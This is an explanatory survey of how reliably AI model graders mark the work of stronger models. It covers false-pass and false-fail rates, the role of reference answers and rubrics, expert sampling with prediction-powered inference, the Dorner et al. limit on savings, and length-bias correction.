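In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long legal research tasks, the grader GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items and the expert majority passed 67.7%. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false fails for every false pass. Together with its kappa of 0.715, these figures imply that it wrongly fails about 10% of good items and wrongly passes about 17% of bad ones. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 instead of a grader with a slightly higher kappa because GPT-5.4's errors were better balanced, and the paper describes the resulting scores as slightly conservative. This description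 holds at the current pass rate, but if the agents' true pass rate rose to 95% and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would pass only about 86% of items and make roughly 12 false fails for every false pass.

If evaluators know both error rates, they can solve the formula for *p*:

$$p = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

A recorded 86% then becomes (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to build both error rates into its estimates, and lets them differ between groups of outputs because a grader may be accurate on some kinds of work and poor on others. Any such correction needs error rates that hold for the model being graded, and rates measured on an older model's work may not.

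### Mistakes that are harder to find

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, both to solve problems and to grade each other's solutions. The 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning all had known answers, which the graders didn't see. For each problem, they picked eight of each model's solutions, half of them correct where possible, and asked every grader whether each one was right.

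Graders missed many more errors in stronger models' work. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The rejection rate fell by similar amounts in all three subjects and for nearly all graders. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. A strong model's errors may still come from the harder of these problems, but difficulty probably doesn't explain the fall, because it had no consistent link with the graders' ability to reject wrong solutions.

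A better explanation may be that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' work. *Judging the Judges* (2024) had already found, on much simpler questions, that graders catch completely wrong answers more easily than partly wrong ones. It also found that graders, especially small ones, tend to pass an answer when in doubt.

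These false-pass rates are high enough to distort a comparison badly. Suppose that a weak model is right 40% of the time and a strong one 60%, and that the grader wrongly fails 10% of both models' correct answers. With false-pass rates of 32% and 83%, the grader would pass 55% of the weak model's answers and 87% of the strong model's. Both scores would be too high, and the gap between them would be 32 points instead of 20. Correcting the strong model's score with the weak model's error rates would raise it to 95%, even further from the true 60%. The two false-pass rates come from selected problems, so the distortion on a whole test may be smaller.

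A higher false-pass rate, *a*, has little effect on the score of a model that is nearly always right. At a true pass rate of 95%, raising *a* from 10% to 80% adds only 3.5 points to the score. But the grader then misses four fifths of the model's failures, which matters a great deal if one of them is a dangerous drug dose.

Graders also fail correct solutions, and Zhou and colleagues found that these false fails became more common as problems got harder. Graders often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of false fails. When the problems were the same, graders accepted stronger models' correct solutions slightly more often. But evaluators give stronger models harder tasks, so in practice model strength and problem difficulty rise together.

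Using a better grader helped least on hard problems and strong models' solutions, where it was most needed. On medium-difficulty problems, graders that solved more problems themselves graded steadily better. On hard mathematics problems, their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, and on strong models' solutions, GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B. These models are all well behind current ones, so the exact figures no longer apply, but Zhou and colleagues reproduced the main result with reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

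A stronger grader may even be worse at grading models from its own family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also used models as both solvers and graders. As the graders got stronger, they passed more wrong solutions from their own family, including their own, and slightly fewer from other families. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes and miss them when grading. This is another possible reason why GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's stronger models. In *Legal Research Bench*, too, each grader agreed least with experts on models from its own provider. The paper concludes that graders weren't lenient towards their own family, but low agreement alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were false passes or false fails.

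A grader's false-pass rate is hard to measure on a very strong model's work because the work contains so few failures. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked its grader on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On one criterion, whether the response described something faithfully, the grader matched the paper's human labels on 102 responses. It had marked every response as faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Its measured false-pass rate was therefore 100%, but with only three cases the true rate could be as low as about 30%. If a model fails 5% of criteria, a random sample of 200 expert marks would contain about ten failures, still too few for a useful estimate.

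Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Zhou and colleagues' on professional work, where experts would have to supply the correct marks. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, lists as an open question whether weaker graders overrate stronger models or misjudge all models.

### What the grader has to work out for itself

A grader can be less capable than the model it marks if the rubric contains enough of the expert's knowledge. The table uses a hypothetical memo on how a company could lower its tax bill.

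| What the grader is given | Example | What it must supply itself | Likely errors on a strong model's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rubric that states everything to check | "Gives the filing deadline as 31 March" | Careful reading | Few |
| A rubric that needs a specialist's interpretation | "Identifies the main legal risk" | Knowledge of which risks matter | False passes for plausible but minor risks |
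| No reference answer | "Is the advice correct?" | The solution | False passes, and false fails on hard tasks |
| A rubric written for a different solution | The memo saves the same tax by another lawful route | The ability to follow that route | False fails |

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, shows how well grading can work with a complete rubric and fixed criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators marked the same responses from four leading models using the same three-way criteria. They agreed on 90% to 93% of marks, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. By the annotators' marks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers to 36.8% of questions, fewer than Kimi K3 (44.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.4%). Its agreement with the annotators was just as high on Kimi's responses as on its own, so being the weaker model on this task didn't make it a worse grader. It slightly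 overcounted complete answers for every model, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and did so most for its own responses.

The annotators studied computer science and AI, so they weren't experts in the subjects of the questions. Kimi's lead over the grader was also under eight points, so we can't infer what happens with a much larger gap.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out for themselves how experts judge sources. Each agent got a short task description, wrote its own rubric for source quality, ran it, inspected the results and revised it. In detecting bad sources, Codex had a kappa of 0.30 with the experts and Claude had 0.03, while a system built with the experts' guidance reached 0.79. The paper concludes that experts make distinctions that a capable model can't easily infer from a task description and examples. The study didn't vary the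 strength of the model that produced the sources, but it suggests that a grader can easily misapply a criterion such as "uses reliable sources".

Law essays show a related problem. *GPBam* (2026) uses a panel of three mid-sized open-weight models to grade answers to German public law exams. As a check, Claude Opus 5 graded 21 essays, one from each of a weaker, a middling and a stronger model on each of seven cases. Opus 5 and the panel ranked the essays within each case almost identically (the average Kendall's tau was 0.88, about what one reversed pair and one tie across the seven cases would produce), but ranking three essays is easy when the models that wrote them differ so much in ability. They agreed less on the scores. The panel seems to deduct fewer points than Opus 5 for invented legal provisions and for conclusions that are the opposite of the correct ones. These are serious legal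 errors, and a grader needs some legal knowledge to notice them in a fluent essay. Opus 5 is also a model, though, so this comparison can't show which scores a law examiner would have given.

### Reference answers and "No Free Labels"

A grader with no reference answer has to solve the task, or at least enough of it to recognise a wrong solution. The clearest evidence is in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions and a full answer to each. One question was about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to write, check and correct. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three people marked each answer and counted it as wrong if it contained any mistake.

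Five of the six models then served as graders. The experts had also marked these models' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows the graders' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when they marked one answer at a time.

| Grader | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | The same, with expert's answer | Questions it got wrong: no reference | The same, with expert's answer |
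| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions the graders had answered incorrectly themselves, their unaided grades were little better than chance. Those questions are harder, but difficulty can't be the whole reason, because giving the graders an expert's answer raised agreement (kappa) to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same questions. Kappas are safer to compare within one set of questions than between those the graders got right and those they got wrong. With expert answers, the small Qwen model could grade the same responses better than GPT-4o did without them. The computer-architecture grader in QUARCH also had expert answers.

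Asking the grader to write its own reference answer first doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer, writing its own reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. PaperBench's grader also writes down what a correct solution would look like before it marks, which may help with methods it understands and hurt with the others.

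The reference answer has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' average kappa was 0.69 when the reference was an expert's answer and 0.61 when it was GPT-4o's own answer, confirmed by experts. With no reference, it was 0.46. With a deliberately wrong reference, it was 0.21 because graders marked correct answers wrong. Checking a model's answer takes less work than writing a new one, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that using a model's own answer as the reference can increase its self-preference.

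Unchecked reference answers can be unreliable. Of the 40 that GPT-4 supplied for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

The study excluded the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict, and all its questions have definite answers. Agreement would probably be lower on open-ended work, even with a good reference. The graders are also old, and newer ones could answer more of these questions. But measuring the strongest models requires questions that are hard for today's graders, so evaluators will keep having the same problem.

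*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's o3 graded mathematical proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without either, o3 scored weak proofs, those that experts gave 0 to 2 points, 1.7 points too high on average. It had particular trouble awarding partial credit on problems it couldn't solve well itself. In 16 of its 20 largest disagreements with the experts, the proof was polished but contained a fundamental logical error.

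Graders also pass some flawed work even when they are able to find the flaws. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, graders often described a serious flaw in a proof and then gave it a passing mark. Replacing the grading scale with a strict choice between pass and fail didn't stop lenient graders from accepting proofs that people rejected. When a grader has already found the flaw, switching to a more capable model might not help. Evaluators could instead have the grader list the flaws and then use a fixed rule to decide whether the proof passes, but this would work only if the grader also judged correctly how serious each flaw was.

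### Correct work that the rubric didn't foresee

As models improve, they may solve a task in ways the task's author never considered. A reference answer can then lead the grader to fail correct solutions, as the deliberately wrong references did. Krumdick and colleagues saw a grader notice that the reference was wrong and mark the answer correctly, but that required the grader to know the right answer without relying on the reference.

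*RefGrader* (2025) explains why grading is hard in competition mathematics. To give fair partial credit, a grader must know how far the attempted approach is from a complete proof. A grader may be able to solve the problem by another method and still not know whether the attempted one could have worked. A single-step grader distinguished correct proofs from incorrect ones fairly well but predicted exact scores poorly. Giving it several reference solutions and having it grade in several steps improved the results substantially. Reference solutions help when someone has already written down the approach being graded.

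A grader can also misjudge a correct answer that has an unexpected form. Models sometimes try a wrong approach, abandon it and then write a valid proof. Human markers judged the final argument, but the grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* also counted the early errors and gave such proofs almost no points.

A grader of new research may have no solution to compare it with. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) presents a method that brings several models' marks closer to human marks, but it needs a marking scheme and a reference solution. Competition organisers write these for every problem, but the paper points out that reviewers of a new theorem have neither, and that writing a good marking scheme without a solution is an unsolved problem.

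### Is checking easier than doing?

A weaker grader could still mark a stronger model reliably if marking work is generally easier than producing it. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to support this view. The researchers gave graders two models' solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Over a whole dataset, the large graders always chose the better model's solutions more often than the weaker model's. Graders with only 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of model pairs.

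But the graders got the ranking right partly because they favoured the better model, whether or not its answer was correct. On problems that only one of the two models had solved, a grader's accuracy could approach 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was.

Such a grader can still rank two models correctly while exaggerating the gap between them. Suppose that only model A is correct on 30% of problems and only model B on 10%, so A leads by 20 points. If the grader chooses correctly 95% of the time when only A is right and 20% of the time when only B is right, it will choose A on 36.5% of all problems and B on 3.5%, a lead of 33 points.

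Stephan and colleagues suspect that the graders respond partly to how stronger models write. A simple classifier could predict 70% to 75% of a grader's decisions from word choice or the sequence of parts of speech, without understanding the mathematics. This is only a correlation, since good reasoning may also have a recognisable style. If graders do rely on style, their rankings will hold only as long as better models also write in a recognisably better way. A new model that wrote like a strong one but made more mistakes would rank too high.

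Another way to test whether a grader can check the work is to have it choose between two models' answers. If it can, the chosen answers should be much more accurate than either model's alone. In the 2024 study, one grader's choices beat the better model by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and another's by 0.3. Having the grader solve the problem too and taking the majority answer usually worked better. Zhou and colleagues got larger gains by having GPT-4o filter each model's solutions to problems of moderate difficulty. Filtering reduced the weaker Gemma2-9B's gap to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, but the strongest models gained much less because GPT-4o missed more of their errors.

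Checking work is clearly easier than producing it when the work contains something to test, such as prime factors, a spreadsheet total or a quotation the grader can look up. But noticing that a proof skips a case or that a memo leaves out the best option isn't necessarily easier, because the grader has to think of the missing case or option itself, much as the author should have.

Rankings of models still seem more reliable than marks for individual answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with experts' scores at 0.96 on basic proof problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. On a larger pool of models, the correlation was 0.87. The paper nonetheless recommends using the grader alongside human checks when the mark for an individual proof has to be right.

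### When experts reach their limit

Experts may also struggle to judge or improve the work of the strongest models. OpenAI had physicians answer HealthBench's questions and gave some of the physicians access to model answers. Inspect Evals lists the scores.

| Who produced the answer | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with models from September 2024 | 0.31 |
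| Physicians with models from April 2025 | 0.48 |
| The April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

Physicians who used the April 2025 models did no better than those models alone. Physicians who used the older models scored well above physicians who used no model, but the list has no score for the older models alone, so it doesn't show how much the physicians added to the models' answers.

These scores come from a model grader with a rubric that rewards completeness, and busy physicians write less than models do, which could explain part of the very low 0.13. GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the April 2025 models, so self-preference could also have hidden a small improvement. The experiment doesn't show that physicians have become poor graders, because writing an answer is a different skill from marking one. A physician who can't add anything to a good answer may still notice a wrong dose in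 it. But the experiment does show that evaluators can't assume an expert's revision will be better than the model's answer, which makes it harder to get reliable reference answers for new tests.

More thorough review may help, because an expert with time to look up sources or rerun an analysis can find errors that a quick reading misses. But it also makes the validation set more expensive, and failures are rarer in that set when the graded model is strong.

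The newest models are already considerably stronger than the graders. OpenAI built GDPval's grader on GPT-5, which scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Astra a score of 167. The index doesn't measure office work, so we can't infer from the 17-point gap how many more errors the grader would make. But OpenAI checked the grader only on work by GPT-5 and models from the same period or earlier, not on Astra's. A sample of expert marks could be used to correct the grader's scores, but Dorner et al. prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it marks, no such correction can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half.

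## How much expert grading can a model grader save?

A model grader can reduce the number of expert marks an evaluation needs without adding its own bias to the score, as long as experts still mark a random sample of the work. The saving depends on how well the grader's marks predict the experts' marks. When the graded model is at least as accurate as the grader, the grader can save at most half of the expert marks.

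### Correcting the grader with a sample of expert marks

The grader marks all the work and experts mark a random sample of it. Evaluators then measure the grader's average error on the sample and subtract it from the grader's overall score. Dorner et al. analyse a version of this method called prediction-powered inference. Let *g* be the grader's mark and *e* the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If experts and grader both mark *n* responses and the grader alone marks another *N*, the corrected pass rate is

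$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - g_j)$$

Suppose the grader passes 70% of 5,000 responses. On a random sample of 200 other responses, it passes 72% and the experts pass 64%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 8 points higher than the experts', so the corrected pass rate for the 5,000 is 70 − 8 = 62%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is. On average, the first sum equals the grader's true pass rate, and the second equals the experts' true pass rate minus the grader's. The grader's rate cancels:

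$$E[\hat{p}] = E[g] + E[e] - E[g] = E[e]$$

If a grader passes everything, the first sum is 1 and the second is the experts' pass rate on the sample minus 1. Together they give the experts' pass rate on the sample, so the grader does no harm but doesn't save any expert marks either.

"Unbiased" here means only that the estimate doesn't tend to be higher or lower than the experts' score would be. If the experts follow a faulty rubric, the corrected score will have the same fault. A grader's bias can also differ a great deal between models, so evaluators need a new sample from each model they grade.

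The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. Dorner et al. show that a grader with 90% agreement can still score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. Without further assumptions, its scores can safely rank two models only if the scores differ by more than 20 points.

A grader can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 of the other 20, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. On those 20 questions, the grader accepts only wrong answers, so it gives A 90 points and B 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95.

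### How the saving depends on the grader

If the grader makes many mistakes, the correction varies a lot from sample to sample, and the corrected score, though unbiased, can be less precise than the experts' average alone. To prevent this, evaluators can take a weighted average of the two. The weight on the corrected score is near 1 if the grader is good and 0 if it is useless. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the experts' average alone.

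The weighted estimate is as precise as an expert sample larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

when the grader has marked an unlimited amount of work. Here *r* is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. The grader's marks account for a share *r*² of the variation in the experts' marks, so experts only have to measure the rest. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33 and saves a quarter of the expert marks. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1.96 and saves about half, and one of 0.9 gives 5.3 and saves 81%.

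Real benchmarks are finite, which lowers the factor somewhat. If experts mark 200 responses and the grader marks 2,000 more, a correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 1.8. Adding more grader marks beyond that helps very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample.

The correlation also depends on the graded model. The table shows a grader that wrongly passes 10% of bad work and wrongly fails 10% of good work, so its agreement with the experts is always 90%.

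| True pass rate | Correlation with experts | Factor | Expert marks saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.77 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.62 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.26 | 1.1 | 7% |

The correlation falls because a growing share of the recorded failures are false fails. Evaluators therefore can't work out from agreement alone how many expert marks they will save. If experts pass 90% of responses, a grader that passes 90% at random would agree with them 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but its marks would not reduce the number of expert marks needed.

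### The theorem of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt

Dorner et al. generalize this pattern to a limit. If the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, then *r*² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the grader can save at most half of the expert marks.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Experts and grader both give yes-or-no marks.
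- The estimate is unbiased.
- Evaluators choose the expert sample at random. The January 2026 revision of the paper makes this explicit and excludes methods that choose later items in light of earlier results.
- The method uses only the marks, and doesn't try to predict from a task's content where the grader will go wrong.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted correction, so the factor 1/(1 − *r*²) is a limit for all of them. The unknowns are the model's true pass rate and the grader's two error rates. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum on the variance of any unbiased estimate of these numbers. For the pass rate, this minimum equals the variance of the weighted correction.

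The second part finds the largest possible *r*² under the theorem's condition:

1. For a given pass rate and agreement, *r*² is largest when the grader passes either all bad work or none of it.
2. If it passes all bad work, *r*² is at most 1/9.
3. If it passes no bad work, *r*² can exceed 1/4 only when agreement is above two thirds, and is then largest when agreement equals the pass rate. Calling that shared value *x*, the largest *r*² is (2*x* − 1)/(2*x*).
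4. This expression rises with *x* but stays below one half for any *x* under 100%.

An example shows why the limit is plausible. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a grader agrees with the experts on 90 of them. The grader and the model then make ten mistakes each. In the best case, the grader rejects all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones, so half of its recorded failures are false. This gives an *r*² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only when the model and the grader are both nearly perfect.

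If the model is right wherever the grader is right, as in the example of the reversed ranking, the limit is much lower. For yes-or-no questions, the factor is then at most 1.125, which saves at most a ninth of the expert marks.

The limit rises if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model. It is a factor of 4 for a grader that makes half as many mistakes and 8 for one that makes a quarter as many, though most graders would save less.

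### Savings in the experiments

Dorner et al. tested graders on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by replacing the answer key with each grader's own answers. They also used MT-Bench, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones to calculate the largest factor by which the grader could reduce expert grading.

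On MMLU, the factor was often well below 2. It exceeded 2 only when one of the leading models marked Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 marked the weaker Llama-3-70B, so the practical limit seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers. On MT-Bench, some factors came close to 2 but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested marked the weakest.

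Using the grader's confidence helped a little. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-405B's yes-or-no marks on MMLU with the probability it gave to each answer, the factor rose for every graded model but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

Correcting each subject separately didn't get around the limit either. MMLU has 57 subjects, and a grader that is weaker overall could still be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 marked the stronger Claude, the factor was below 2 in all 57. When Claude marked GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in only six.

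Earlier studies of the method found similar savings. Dorner et al. report that the gains in these studies were rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra expert marks and never reached 100%. The automatic metrics of 2018, such as BLEU and ROUGE, gave a gain of only about 10%.

### Do rubrics raise the limit?

None of these experiments used a rubric. On MMLU, a grader could recognise a wrong answer only if it knew the right one, so grading was as hard as taking the test. Dorner et al. say that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than the task. A rubric criterion that states the exact fact to look for can make grading that much easier.

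The theorem applies whenever the grader's agreement with experts is no higher than the model's pass rate, however the grader marks responses, including with a rubric. Evaluators can check this by comparing the grader's error rate with the model's failure rate. On QUARCH, the computer-architecture test, the grader had reference answers and disagreed with experts on 10.6% of responses, while the models failed 45.5%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. It would apply if a future model failed only 5% and the grader still erred on 10.6%.

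Published kappas give a rough idea of the savings in expert-level tests. For yes-or-no marks, kappa equals *r* when the grader and experts pass the same share of answers, and is slightly lower when they don't. The table applies the factor 1/(1 − *r*²) to results from earlier sections.

| Test and grader | Kappa with experts | Approximate factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 (kappa estimated from macro-F1) | 0.42 | 1.2 |
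| PanCanBench, GPT-5 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro (kappa estimated from macro-F1) | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 2.0 |
| QUARCH, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 | 2.7 |

These kappas combine several graded models, so the factor for the strongest of them could be lower. If the legal agents' true pass rate rose from 68% to 95% while GPT-5.4's error rates stayed the same, the factor would fall from about 2 to 1.3.

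The low factor on HealthBench is partly due to disagreement among the physicians. Their estimated kappa with each other is only 0.36, so a second physician's marks would predict the first's no better than GPT-4.1's do. When experts disagree this much, even an excellent grader can't greatly reduce the number of marks they need to make.

Whole rubrics may allow larger savings than single criteria. An expert has to read the entire response to mark any of it, so evaluators usually sample responses and use their total scores. The weighted correction still reduces expert grading by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is now the correlation between the model's and the expert's total scores. But the cap of 2 no longer applies, because a total isn't a yes-or-no mark. Random mistakes on single criteria partly cancel in a total, and a grader that adds five points to every response's score doesn't lower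 the correlation.

Totals may not correlate highly, however. On the business school cases, the rank correlation was 0.54, based on only ten answers. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the factor would be about 1.4.

### Solving for the true pass rate

Evaluators can also have experts mark a sample and use it to estimate the grader's false-pass rate, *a* (how often it passes answers the experts failed), and its false-fail rate, *b* (how often it fails answers they passed). They can then estimate the true pass rate as (recorded rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

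*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem using a grader that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect responses and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. This grader would give a score of 30% to a model that is always wrong and 90% to one that is always right. It overrates every model with a true score below 75% and underrates every model above that. The paper recommends reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

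That uncertainty can be large. The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error from 200 expert marks to those from unlimited marks by the grader with 10% error rates.

| Method | True pass rate 50% | True pass rate 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert marks alone | ±6.9 points | ±3.0 points |
| Subtracting the grader's average error | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |
| The same, with the best weight | ±4.2 | ±2.6 |
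| Solving for the true pass rate | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |

At a pass rate of 95%, solving for the true rate from the grader's error rates is much less precise than using the expert marks alone. This method uses the expert sample only to estimate the error rates and ignores the sample's own pass rate, which is already a good estimate. Subtracting the grader's average error without a weight is also worse than using the expert marks alone.

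Solving is more useful when the error rates come from a set of work with a different mix of good and bad responses. For example, evaluators could have experts mark a set with many failures to get a better estimate of *a*. This works only if the error rates are the same for the new model, and they often change when the graded model is stronger.

The formula can't recover the true pass rate when *a* and *b* add up to 1, because the grader then records the same pass rate whatever the true one is. When the sum is close to 1, a small error in the recorded rate causes a large error in the estimate. With a false-pass rate of 83%, as one grader had on strong mathematics solutions, and a false-fail rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate would move the estimate by about 14 points.

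### Bounds on the error rates

Evaluators who know only a range for each of a grader's error rates can still bound the true pass rate, but the bounds are useful only if those ranges are fairly narrow. Suppose the grader records a pass rate of 86%. If evaluators are confident that *a* is between 5% and 15% and *b* is between 8% and 12%, the true pass rate must be between 92% and 98%. If they know only that *a* is between 10% and 80% and *b* is between 5% and 10%, it could be anything from 40% to 95%.

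*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* combines such bounds with expert marks. The method looks for the pass rate and error rates, within the bounds, that best explain all the marks together. The paper derives the bounds from the expert sample, as ranges that should contain each error rate with 75% probability, so the method still needs expert marks. In principle, the bounds could come from outside knowledge instead.

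The bounds prevent the method from estimating implausible error rates when there are few expert marks. But they also allow some bias, so the theorem of Dorner et al. doesn't apply to the method. If the bounds are wrong, more data doesn't remove the bias. The bound on false fails matters most for a strong model. When 5% of the model's responses are failures, a small mistake in *b* distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in *a*.

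The gains were modest. On detecting toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, which is worth about 10% more expert marks. A version that treats the grader's confident and uncertain marks separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few expert marks. In the main experiments, the graders were much larger than the models they graded (for example, Llama-3.3-70B marked Alpaca-7B), so the results don't show how well the method works when the graded model is stronger than the grader.

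### Choosing which work the experts mark

Before correcting a grader's scores, evaluators may want to know whether it is good enough to use. Unell and colleagues try to answer this with fewer expert marks by choosing more carefully what the experts mark. Their method, Metric Match, has other language models mark everything and calculates how well the grader agrees with them. It then draws 20 random samples and picks the one where this agreement is closest to that on the full set. Experts mark only that sample.

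Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in estimating a grader's agreement with people by 18.7%, compared with one random sample. Evaluators could reach the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human marks. In a medical example, the method saved $1,041.67.

The saving applies to measuring the grader's reliability, not to estimating the graded model's score. Unell and colleagues also accept some bias in their estimate because they care more about keeping its total error small. They assume that if the grader's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people will be typical there too. This assumption could fail if the models share mistakes that experts would notice, because comparing the models wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

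### When the bias can't be measured

Some evaluators try to remove a grader's bias without any expert marks. In pairwise comparisons, they often add answer length to the statistical model that turns wins into ratings, hoping to separate a preference for long answers from real quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone can't separate the two. The usual model says that the grader prefers answer *i* to answer *k* with probability

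$$\sigma\big(q_i - q_k + c\,(x_i - x_k) + h\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *q* is an answer's quality, *x* is its length, *c* is the grader's preference for length and *h* is its preference for the answer shown first. If *c* falls by some amount and each answer's quality rises by that amount times the answer's length, every probability stays the same.

If one answer is a unit longer than another and wins 73% of comparisons, it could be one unit better and the grader unaffected by length, or the two could be equally good and the grader biased towards length by one unit. Both explanations fit equally well, however many comparisons the grader makes. In 48 sets of real grader verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was right. Evaluators can, however, measure a grader's preference for the answer shown first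 by showing it the same pair in both orders.

Software still produces a "corrected" ranking because the statistical model includes a prior assumption that quality and length are unrelated. If that assumption is false, the correction removes real differences in quality. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it became harmful once that correlation reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

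On real data, correcting a model grader for features such as length helped in one case and hurt in another. On one subset of LLMBar's misleading answer pairs, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human choices from 58% to 86%, although the size of the correction was set using those human choices. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. After correcting for length, the ranking found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

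Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger model, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking matches them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule led to the correction being used in 59% of the cases where length was misleading and never where length reflected quality. The other is to write the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them directly measures the grader's bias.

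HealthBench Professional's length adjustment resembles this second approach, but a model asked for a longer answer may also add useful content.

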